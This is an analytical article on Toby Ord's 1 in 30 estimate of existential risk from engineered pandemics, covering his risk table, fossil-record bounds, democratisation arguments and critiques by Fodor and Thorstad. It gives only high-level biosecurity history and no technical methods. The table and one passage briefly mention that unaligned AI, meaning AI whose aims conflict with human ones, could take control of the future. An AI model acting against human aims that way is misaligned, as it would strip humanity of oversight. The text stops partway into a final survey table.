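# Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics

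## What Ord estimated in 2020 and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Toby Ord is an Australian moral philosopher at Oxford University. His early work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. In March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading, he published *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on the dangers that could end humanity's future. In it, he argues that people now pose a far larger threat to that future than nature does, and that the danger is still growing.

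One of those dangers is the engineered pandemic, an outbreak of a pathogen that people altered or designed, whether it escapes by accident or somebody releases it on purpose. Ord put the chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30, more than three hundred times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics.

### The figures and how Ord meant them

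Both numbers come from Table 6.1 of the book, which lists Ord's estimates for every danger he considered. He discussed the table at length with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation of which he was a trustee. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published the conversation, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, in the week the book came out. In the table, "anthropogenic" means caused by people, and "unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human ones.

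| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next hundred years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
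| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | about 1 in 6 | about 17% |

The rows add up to 19%, or just under 18% if one treats the risks as independent. Both figures are close to 1 in 6, given how much the estimates are rounded. Engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of the total.

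These are personal best guesses. Where a science offers a number, Ord reports it: astronomers put the chance of being hit by an asteroid more than ten kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. How likely humanity would be to survive the impact is another matter, and there he had to use judgement. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to cordon off his subjective estimates in the table and did not think the preceding chapters would compel a reader to accept them. But he felt it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only as serious or severe. Some people avoid numbers because they don't want to be pinned down; in *The Precipice* Ord writes that he would "love to be pinned down", so that others can see whether they can improve on him. (Critics took him up on this, mostly to complain that the 1 in 30 has no derivation.)

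In the table's caption, Ord asks readers to treat each figure as the right order of magnitude and warns that it "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". His estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics could therefore be anything from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA was surprised that the range was so narrow, and suspected that even after years of research one might not know how many zeros belong on the end of such numbers. A commenter replied that the two parts of the caption make the same claim, since rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This explains the caption but doesn't show that the range is wide enough. MichaelA also noted that a risk of 1 in 30 cannot be a hundred times higher, but could be a hundred or a thousand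 times lower.

Each row of the table gives the chance of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is usually much less likely than the disaster that might cause it. Ord put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given century at about 1 in 200, but the chance of an eruption that destroys humanity's potential at only 1 in 10,000. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He didn't give Wiblin and colleagues a similar breakdown for engineered pandemics, so his 1 in 30 estimate doesn't indicate how often he would expect a terrible engineered pandemic that humanity survives.

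Ord guessed that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 for a century in which humanity mostly ignored these risks. He halved that to 1 in 6 because he expected people to respond as AI and biotechnology matured and near misses became impossible to ignore. His 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics presumably already reflects some of that response, though he gave no separate business-as-usual figure for pandemics.

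Ord's estimates cover the hundred years from publication, to about 2120, but the philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, restates both pandemic figures as risks "by 2100". If the danger were spread evenly over the century, 1 in 30 over a hundred years would be about 1 in 37 over eighty, a small change compared with a factor of three. The difference would matter more if most of the danger came late in the period, as Ord probably thought. He said that he did not really think catastrophes from engineered pandemics or AI could happen the following year, but that they could well happen within the hundred years. For the same reason, dividing the figure into shorter periods may mislead, as when *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) derives a risk of about 0.6% over twenty years.

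### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

In *The Precipice*, an April 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord said, "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential." An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. He based his definition on one by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford colleague who had written about existential risks in 2002.

Ord uses "potential" to mean the value of the best long-term futures that humanity could realistically achieve. Extinction would reduce the range of possible futures to one, that of an Earth without people. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would leave survivors, but with only a few meagre futures open to them. In what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation would continue but be permanently stuck in a terrible form.

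Under this definition, a catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent. In *The Precipice*, Ord excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, because humanity could recover from them. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten and set technology back by centuries would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt. In *We're all playing Russian roulette*, Lofthouse (2020) compared Ord's 1 in 6 with the even odds that the cosmologist Martin Rees had given in 2003 for a collapse of civilisation. Ord answered that he and Rees were estimating different things. Rees had included collapses from which civilisation might recover. From talking to him, Ord thought that Rees would put the chance of extinction below 1 in 6.

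Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be well before people die. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when deflecting it or storing food could still have worked. A pandemic that began in 2110 and left a doomed remnant of humanity would therefore fall inside the hundred years, even if the last survivors lived long past 2120.

Many people quote Ord's figures as chances of extinction alone. Robert Wiblin introduced the table that way while speaking with Ord, and his co-host Arden Koehler did the same with the 1 in 30. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* describes Ord's figure in a table as covering a pandemic that kills all humans "or human potential", but then calls it a 3% chance of extinction in the text. If Ord gave collapse much weight, his estimate of the chance of extinction could be much lower than these figures.

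### Whether civilisation would come back

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if it left no civilisation anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago, and if the survivors were more likely to go extinct than to rebuild. Falling back to the technology of 1500 would not be enough. Koehler suggested that people living without civilisation would face roughly the low natural extinction risk of their remote ancestors, and so might survive for a very long time. Ord broadly agreed, unless whatever caused the collapse had also damaged the planet. He would still count the collapse itself as the existential catastrophe, because it would have been the decisive event in human history, with extinction more likely than recovery to follow, however long it took.

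Ord said he was unsure that he had chosen the right level of collapse. Smaller collapses are easier to recover from, but they are also more likely and may pose more danger overall. He mentioned that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had worried more about a fall to a pre-industrial world and whether industry would ever return. Wiblin thought there was reason to take that seriously because there has been only one industrial revolution, and some historians think it depended on particular accidents of technology and politics.

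Ord had two main reasons for optimism about the more drastic collapse. First, civilisation arose independently at least five times in different parts of the world, which he found very hard to reconcile with only a 10% chance of its coming back. Second, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but European civilisation faltered without collapsing, even regionally. In a passage of the book that Thorstad quotes, Ord infers that civilisation would probably survive future events with similar death rates, even global ones.

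The Black Death is evidence about whether a pandemic would bring civilisation down, and the repeated origins of civilisation are evidence about whether it would return. Both are limited evidence about the case that matters most, a pathogen designed to kill. Such a pathogen could leave far fewer people alive than the plague did, and the societies that first built cities had not just lived through a disaster like that. Still, both are better evidence than the literature on fallen empires, which Ord dismissed as almost irrelevant. When Rome fell, many of its people lived on, the eastern half of the empire continued, and China and the Americas were unaffected.

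Ord said that he makes no claim in the book about how likely unrecoverable collapse is, that he was no expert on it, and that he treated it as a real possibility but did not rely on it entirely. He told Wiblin and colleagues that other people's estimates of the chance of recovery range from about 10% to 99.9%, though there is very little information on the question.

Humanity's long survival does little to narrow that range. Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which Ord takes as strong evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Koehler asked whether the same reasoning could reassure us about civilisation, but it offers little reassurance because civilisation is much younger. Cities, writing and law go back only about 50 centuries, which by Ord's reckoning allows a risk of about 2% per century, and industry goes back about two centuries,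 which allows 50%.

At a risk of 2% per century, the chance of lasting 50 centuries is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. At 50% per century, the chance of lasting two centuries is 25%. Outcomes with those odds are common, so the record cannot rule out risks that high. These figures are upper limits on the risk the evidence allows, and the 50% is not an estimate of how fragile industrial society is.

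### What the disagreement does to the 1 in 30

A small calculation shows how much hangs on recovery. The inputs are purely illustrative and none of them is Ord's. Leaving dystopia aside, the existential risk from engineered pandemics is

total risk = P(extinction) + P(global collapse without extinction) × P(no recovery)

Suppose the chance of a global collapse without extinction is 3% over the century. If the chance of no recovery is 0.1%, the optimists' figure, collapse adds 0.003% (about 1 in 33,000) to the total risk. If it is 90%, the pessimists' figure, collapse adds 2.7% (about 1 in 37). Depending on the chance of recovery, the same pandemics with the same death tolls could account for almost none of a risk as large as Ord's, or for most of it.

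To reach Ord's total of 1 in 30, the optimist needs a chance of outright extinction of about 3.3%, while the pessimist needs only about 0.6%, or 1 in 160. Two people could therefore agree on Ord's total and differ by a factor of five on how likely an engineered pandemic is to kill everyone. An argument that no pathogen could reach every person would remove almost all of the optimist's estimated risk but leave most of the pessimist's.

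(If one applied Ord's test from the interview literally, the result would be cruder still. A collapse with a 40% chance of no recovery would not count at all, and one with a 60% chance would count in full. The weighted version above seems closer to what "unrecoverable" ordinarily means.)

Ord did not publish a split between extinction and permanent collapse for engineered pandemics. For natural ones, in another passage that Thorstad quotes, he writes that most of the remaining risk would come from permanent collapse, because the fossil record is such strong evidence against extinction. He emphasizes attackers who want to kill everyone elsewhere, so he may have given extinction a larger share of the 1 in 30, but this is a guess about his reasoning.

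## Why Ord put engineered pandemics far above natural ones

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the largest catastrophes humanity has suffered were pandemics, but that none came close to destroying its long-term potential. He gave Wiblin and colleagues rough death tolls for three. The Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of the world's population in the fourteenth century. The diseases Europeans carried to the Americas during the Columbian Exchange may have killed up to 90% of the people there, or about 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed around 5% of humanity. The figure for the Americas is the least certain, because nobody knows how many people lived there beforehand, and war and colonial occupation also killed many of them.

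None of these pandemics was both widespread and deadly enough to threaten everyone. The Black Death never reached some continents, and although the 1918 influenza spread almost everywhere, most people who caught it survived. Ord infers mainly from Europe's recovery from the plague that civilisation would probably survive similar death rates worldwide. The Columbian Exchange fits that inference less well because outsiders took over the land, so nobody can tell whether societies that had lost nine in ten people would have rebuilt by themselves.

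### The fossil record argument

History includes too few pandemics to show how often a much worse one might occur, so Ord looks at the 2,000 centuries that Homo sapiens has survived. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been a constant r per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would have been (1 − r)^2000, which falls very fast as r rises.

| Extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
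|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

We can therefore rule out a constant risk of 1% per century. At 0.1%, our survival would have taken some luck, but not an unusual amount. And 2,000 centuries are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century from 1 in 10,000 with any confidence.

In a passage of the book that Thorstad quotes, Ord calls any risk above 0.1% per century "incompatible" with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. Our own species' record is too short to justify that word, since at that risk people would survive 2,000 centuries about one time in seven. The longer record of similar species does justify it. The genus Homo, which includes Homo erectus and other extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old, and at 0.1% per century its chance of lasting that long is again about 2 in a billion.

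Part of the argument's appeal is that it works without a list of dangers. Scientists discovered many of the known natural threats only in the last hundred years, and Ord sees no particular sign that the discoveries are ending. But our ancestors lived through any natural danger that has been there all along, whether or not anybody had noticed it.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to bound the natural extinction rate. They assumed a constant rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then compared how likely different rates make our survival, relative to a baseline rate so low that survival was almost certain. If a rate makes our survival a tenth as likely as the baseline does, they have "modest confidence" that the true rate is lower, and if it makes survival a millionth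 as likely, they are nearly certain. The probability that the true rate is higher also depends on prior beliefs, so these relative likelihoods don't give it directly. For a relative likelihood L, the bound on μ is −ln(L)/t. The table converts their annual bounds to bounds per century.

| Survival record | Years | Bound per century, modest confidence | Bound per century, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
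| Homo sapiens, dated from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Homo sapiens, dated from an older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Genus Homo | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

For Homo sapiens alone, these bounds are looser than the 1 in 2,000 that Ord usually quotes, which is one divided by the number of centuries our species has survived. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that total natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is close to the bound for the whole genus Homo at modest confidence, so it seems to depend on counting our extinct relatives' survival as our own.

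One worry about this reasoning is that only survivors can do it. If thousands of planets had people on them and nearly all of those people died out, the few who remained would still look back on an unbroken record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this problem by adding a step that a species must take before it can study its own past, such as developing language or science, and counting only the histories in which that step comes before extinction. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the species that became observers would mostly have done so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the ability to study the past typically took a million, the few species that developed it in time would look back on about 1,000 years of survival, far less than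 the 200,000 years in our own record.

The correction fails if becoming an observer always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, since every observer would then see a long record whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. In their example, humans face an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and need exactly 200,000 years to become observers. They would survive that long about once in 500 million tries (the paper has 200 million, apparently a slip). Anyone who accepts that much luck should also allow some chance of observers arriving early. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing does not look fixed.

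Other species provide a check, because their extinctions have little bearing on whether anyone is around to count them. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about 1 in 5,600 per century, comfortably within the bounds for Homo sapiens. Ord was still a little cautious in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said he doesn't actively use theories about observers in the book, but that some of those theories, if true, would create problems for its claims.

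### Why the argument fits pandemics only loosely

The fossil record can put an upper limit on a risk only if that risk has not grown over time. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes meet this condition, but the risk from pandemics may not, because people now live much closer together, keep huge numbers of farm animals and fly between continents in hours. Ord said the new coronavirus had reached people through some kind of human action and then travelled by aeroplane, so neither its origin nor its spread was entirely natural. He therefore does not class even "natural" pandemics with asteroids and volcanoes. He finds it convenient to draw the line between natural and anthropogenic risks where the fossil record argument stops working.

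Other changes have made people safer. They understand how diseases spread, have antibiotics and quarantine, and can sequence a new pathogen's DNA during an outbreak. They also live on many continents, whereas Homo sapiens lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of its 200,000 years.

Ord doesn't know whether all this has raised or lowered the risk on balance, and he counts the uncertainty as bad news because it weakens a once powerful argument that the risk was tiny. But the risk would have to grow at least twentyfold to go from 1 in 2,000 per century to 1%, which he considers unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar calculation for a more extreme claim. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 on their tightest bound.

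Most of the remaining risk from natural pandemics therefore comes from permanent collapse, which the fossil record does much less to rule out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is compatible with the bounds on extinction, but he can't have derived it from them, so it is a judgement, like his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

### Intent

The bounds also do not show that engineered pandemics are especially dangerous. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that without a long track record, we lose one way of showing that a risk is low, but that this gives us no reason to think it is high. He added that our long survival might still offer a little comfort about new dangers, because humanity may have survived partly through resilience, which would help against man-made disasters too.

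Ord's positive reason for a high estimate is intent. Natural selection favours pathogens that leave many descendants, and killing the host usually makes it harder for them to spread. But a human designer might want to kill as many people as possible, or everyone, and could look for combinations of properties that evolution doesn't tend to favour. Ord said that this is what makes the chance "so much higher".

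The contrast between evolution and deliberate design can be overstated. Evolution is not directed at killing everyone, but it has had far more trials than any laboratory, and some of the difficulties of making a pathogen both deadly and easy to spread may also apply to designers. How much intent matters depends on how much control biotechnology gives them.

### Scientists, states and omnicidal groups

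Ord discussed three potential sources of a dangerous engineered pathogen: scientists doing gain-of-function research, states developing weapons, and groups that want to kill everyone. In that order, the intention to cause a catastrophe gets stronger, but the resources available tend to shrink.

Gain-of-function researchers make pathogens more infectious or more lethal to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Ord expects little of the 1 in 30 risk to come from this research. The modified strains may be somewhat worse than natural ones, but he doesn't think they are thousands of times worse, and even if one escaped, it would be very hard for it to kill everyone.

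He is nevertheless scathing about the safety of such work, including the 2012 experiments that made a bird flu transmissible between mammals. Pathogens have escaped even from laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, leaked from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory got its licence back after repairs, and two weeks later it leaked again. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should work on enhanced pathogens of this kind until there are laboratories from which nothing has ever escaped.

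These accidents are good evidence that a laboratory could start a pandemic, but much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe, for the reason Ord gives when he discounts gain-of-function research. An escape would matter more to his estimate if the pathogen came from a weapons programme, where the designers had tried to make it as harmful as possible.

Many states have run biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union's was the largest. But Koehler pointed out that a state would try hard not to infect its own people, which is a reason to avoid a pathogen that spreads without limit. The desire for a deterrent might outweigh that reason. In the book, as quoted by Thorstad, Ord acknowledges that there is no evidence of anyone deliberately trying to create a pathogen that threatened all of humanity, but suggests that the logic of mutually assured destruction could push superpowers or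 rogue states towards one. He told the Future of Life Institute that North Korea, for example, might want such a weapon to make sure that nobody ever invaded it.

The main international barrier to biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Ord is glad it exists but doesn't expect it to be enough. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for years after signing. When the book came out, the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Wiblin wondered why a billionaire didn't pay for more staff. Ord wasn't sure, but he thought that the treaty's founders had fixed the number of permanent posts, that the convention might be unable to accept private money, and that a country offering to increase the budget tenfold might seem to be buying influence. More money wouldn't solve everything, because it is harder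 to check that a country has no biological weapons programme than that it has no nuclear one.

A ban can even backfire. An earlier treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that such weapons must be especially effective if Western powers wanted to outlaw them.

So far, biological weapons have killed few people compared with natural pandemics. Ord doesn't find this very reassuring, partly because there is so little data and partly because the deaths seem to follow a power law, in which a few enormous events account for most of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks killing a hundred times as many people are only ten times rarer. The larger attacks would then cause ten times as many deaths on average, even though a short historical record might contain none of them. A record with few deaths is therefore not proof of safety.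 But we can't tell whether the pattern continues all the way up to the death of everyone, since no event of that size has happened.

Omnicidal groups have the most dangerous aims but, at present, the least ability to achieve them. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues he guessed that, over the whole century, more of the 1 in 30 risk comes from individuals and small groups than from states. If gain-of-function research contributes very little, this would put the risk from small groups at roughly 1 in 60 or more. That is remarkably high for the people with the fewest resources, and it depends on them becoming much more capable.

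### Democratisation and the missing track record

Ord expects that to happen through the democratisation of biotechnology, the spread of tools and skills from a few experts to many people. One can write his argument as a product:

expected number of attempts = number of people able to act × share of them who would

These numbers are illustrative, and Ord gives none of his own. If 1 in 10 million people would try to kill everyone given the means, and 1,000 people have the means, the chance that any of them will try is about 1 in 10,000. If a million people have the means, the chance is almost 1 in 10. Wider access alone raises the risk nearly a thousandfold, even if people become no more malicious.

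Ord puts so little weight on the absence of past attempts because the record is too short to rule out much. The arithmetic is the same as for the fossil record, with people in place of centuries. If 1,000 people had once had the necessary skills, and 1 in 1,000 people were willing to misuse them, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing no attempt. With a million capable people, the same share would imply about a thousand attempts.

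Wiblin said his picture of the world led him to expect far more midsize disasters than actually happen. Ord agreed that their rarity is some evidence of how rarely people want to do terrible things, or how often others stop them. But Wiblin also suggested that when only professors can use a technology, years of training may filter out the most unstable people. If so, making the technology easier to use would increase both the number and the share of capable people who would misuse it.

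Ord's evidence that access is widening includes CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. By his account, students could reproduce both breakthroughs within a year or two. The cost of sequencing a genome had also fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. These examples show how quickly a technique can spread once published, but they are less informative about how quickly people will become able to cause an existential catastrophe, which would take much more than repeating one known technique.

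The risk also depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which Ord does not estimate. A risk of 1 in 60 could come from a single expected attempt with a 1 in 60 chance of success, or from ten attempts with a 1 in 600 chance each. He told Wiblin that he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities, because a detailed answer could help someone do harm. He also said that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things.

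Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 330 times his estimate for natural ones. He allows that each estimate could be three times too high or too low, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 37 to 3,000. His argument gives good grounds for thinking that engineered pandemics are the greater danger, provided that people could make a sufficiently destructive pathogen at all. How much greater is a matter of judgement, mostly about the chance that an attempt would succeed. Someone who agreed with Ord about everything else, but thought each small-group attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, would put the risk from those groups at about 1 in 6,000. That is still higher than his figure for natural pandemics, but less than twice as high.

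## Objections from 2020 to 2023 and the replies to them

Ord never estimated the probability that an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, and his critics focused on that omission. Fodor (2020) put the risk of human extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2 in a million over the next century, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. He published this estimate in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers disputed the review.

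### Fodor's five steps

Fodor listed five things that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause human extinction is possible at all | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Making it becomes feasible within the century | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Somebody makes and releases it | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
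| Public policy fails in all major nations | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% | 1 in 500,000 |

He asked readers not to take the numbers very seriously. He gave them to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and where.

The dispute is about Fodor's inputs rather than his method, although multiplying a string of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Five steps at one half each would give 1 in 32, almost exactly Ord's figure. Fodor's steps average about 7% (the geometric mean), roughly a seventh of one half. The first input matters most. Raising it from 1% to 50% and leaving the rest alone would make the total 1 in 10,000, which is also Ord's estimate for natural pandemics.

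A better objection is that the steps may not be independent. Fodor treats them as roughly independent but also describes each probability as conditional on the earlier steps. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if they are conditional, but when estimating the later ones it's easy to forget how strange the world would already be. Suppose that attackers' tools are far better than defenders' in one future out of ten, and that policy and medicine both fail in that future and both work in the other nine. Each then fails 10% of the time, and they also fail together 10% of the time, rather than the 1% that independence would give. By Fodor's fifth step, somebody has released a pathogen capable of causing extinction and every major government has failed to contain it. A 90% chance that medicine still stops it looks generous. Even so, raising the probabilities of the last two steps to 50% each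 only brings the total to 1 in 20,000.

Another commenter pointed out that Fodor estimates the risk of extinction, while Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse. The commenter didn't think this explained much of the gap between the two estimates, because Ord seemed fairly optimistic about recovery.

### Could anyone make such a pathogen, and would they?

Fodor bases his 1% for the first step partly on how many people would have to die. He takes 7,000 as the smallest viable human population, so a pandemic would have to kill, directly or indirectly, more than 99.9999% of people. The deadliest disease he knows of that spreads readily between people kills about 90% of those infected. His threshold is probably too strict, since 7,000 survivors scattered over the world would not form one population. But a pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would still leave nearly 80 million people, who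 seem unlikely to all die out.

Fodor also argues that a pathogen's traits trade off against one another. Changing how it spreads may make it less deadly, for example, and designing around such trade-offs would take far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. A commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but found the 1% "oddly strong", because a pathogen that evolution doesn't produce may still be physically possible. The commenter also expected people to get much better at finding such pathogens over the next hundred years. The objection seems right about the first step, where Fodor needs to be nearly certain that no such pathogen could exist, and evidence from natural diseases can't justify that certainty. His evidence fits the second step better, since it shows how hard such a pathogen would be to develop.

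Fodor also argues that an untested pathogen would almost certainly fail to kill everyone, and that nobody could run large trials on people without attracting attention. A 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson had argued that most of the danger comes from the many people who each have a small chance of causing harm. Montague (2023) makes a point similar to Fodor's in reply, arguing that the research programme needed to develop such a pathogen would leave extensive traces that intelligence agencies could look for. If so, small groups account for much less of the risk than Ord guessed. The argument is weaker for states, as Fodor concedes in the case of North Korea.

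He doubts that a state would want such a weapon, though. Nuclear weapons deter because a country can show that it has them, everyone knows what they do, and there is no practical defence. To prove it had a deadly new pathogen, a state would probably have to reveal enough for others to prepare against it. The commenter with the biosecurity background replied that states have built biological weapons meant to spread widely and kill large numbers of civilians, whether or not this made strategic sense. The Soviet Union kept its programme secret, and a secret weapon deters nobody, so deterrence can't have been the whole motive. This doesn't show that a state would want a weapon that would also kill its own people.

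Ord worries that wider access to biotechnology will put it in the hands of somebody malicious. Fodor's last argument is that wider access also helps people who want to detect, prevent and cure disease, and they are far more numerous and better funded. The American death rate from infectious disease fell by about 90% over the twentieth century, and a successful response in one country might be enough to prevent extinction. Ord's neglect of these defences is a serious omission, though past progress was against diseases that nobody had designed to defeat medicine. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) allowed for that difference in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assuming that bringing health systems everywhere up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but existential risk by only 1%.

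### Thorstad's complaint about the missing path

In December 2023, Thorstad went through the book's chapter on pandemics one danger at a time to see what in it supports the two figures. He found that it lists familiar facts that sceptics also accept, such as laboratory escapes, cheaper sequencing and too few staff for the weapons treaty, but does not show how they lead to an estimate of 1 in 30. He did not offer an estimate of his own.

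Thorstad also thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics has little support. Past pandemics and the fossil record suggest resilience, and in his view Ord asserts, without arguing for it, that most of the remaining risk lies in permanent collapse. Probabilities can be far smaller than 1 in 10,000, and Thorstad doubts anyone believes that 10,000 "random re-rolls" of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe.

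Steven Byrnes, commenting on Thorstad's post, called this very misleading, because COVID-19 killed well under 5% of the people it infected and the worry is about much deadlier natural pandemics. He suggested imagining 10,000 natural pandemics and asking how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90%. Vasco Grilo, who had shared the post on the forum, agreed that these were the right questions and took Thorstad's point to be that Ord hadn't addressed them. Ord's figure is also for a century rather than a single pandemic. If a century brought ten natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000 per century would mean only about 1 in 100,000 for each. Thorstad is right that nothing in the book singles out 1 in 10,000, but a lower figure for natural pandemics would only widen the gap between it and the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, without reducing the 1 in 30.

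On laboratory research, Thorstad notes that a thousand-page risk assessment commissioned by the American government in 2014 never mentions existential risk. Its worst modelled outbreak kills 80 million people. This does little to weaken Ord's estimate, because he expected little of the risk to come from gain-of-function research. But it means that some of the chapter's most vivid material adds little support for the estimate.

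Thorstad cites experts who see little evidence that amateurs could cause a catastrophe. Byrnes also objected that Ord's estimate covers the biology of 2085 as well as today's, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. Grilo replied that one could still extrapolate, for instance by checking whether laboratory accidents have risen as sequencing got cheaper, and that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too. Byrnes's point shows that one can't infer that amateurs won't be able to cause a catastrophe this century from their inability to do so now, but it doesn't supply the number for 2085 that Ord needs.

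Thorstad also wrote that "most experts" are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. A commenter called ClimateDoc looked up the evidence in an earlier post and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four. Another commenter, JWS, noted that specialists in a recent forecasting tournament gave a median of about 1%, which is too close to Ord's 3.3% to count as deep scepticism. Thorstad had called the claim uncontroversial, but the evidence he gave did not support that.

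### Three cases that both sides cite

**The Soviet weapons programme.** Thorstad quotes passages in which Ord describes more than a dozen secret laboratories, 9,000 scientists and reported stockpiles of over 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short. He quotes a weapons expert who judged that in 20 years the Soviets "really didn't get that far" and never had a biological weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. The commenter Larks replied that the most dangerous work would also have been the most secret.

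Usefulness in battle is an odd test of this risk, however, because armies want weapons they can aim and control, and a pathogen that could threaten everyone would be a poor weapon by that standard. The Soviet record is better evidence about how hard the engineering is. If thousands of state-backed scientists struggled to get what they wanted, a small group with 1980s technology would have had little hope. As before, the question is how much this tells us about a small group in 2085.

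Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Ord calls it perhaps the best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also written that it sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Thorstad says this is false, and that research on the group makes this clear. JWS, who criticized other parts of Thorstad's post, thought Thorstad had successfully challenged Ord's account of the cult.

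Without Aum, few known examples of omnicidal groups remain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also name the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued in writing for human extinction, and R.I.S.E., which wanted to kill most of humanity but not all. But Ord's argument requires only that such people occasionally appear among millions with the means. Thorstad's more important point is that the cult's motives matter less than whether people like this will get the means, which Ord had to show. Aum had money and trained scientists and still failed with anthrax.

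Ord reports that H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, and that it became transmissible between mammals in Ron Fouchier's 2012 study. Fodor thinks readers will combine the two facts and imagine an airborne flu that kills 60% of its victims. In the study, none of the six ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, and it spread less well than the 2009 pandemic flu. Fodor is right that Ord's passage gives this impression. But six ferrets are too few to show what the virus would do to people, so the result only weakly supports Fodor's general claim about trade-offs.

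### The earlier estimates

Others had put numbers on this risk before Ord. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of participants at a conference in Oxford run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre there. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100.

| Median answer | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
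|---|---|---|---|
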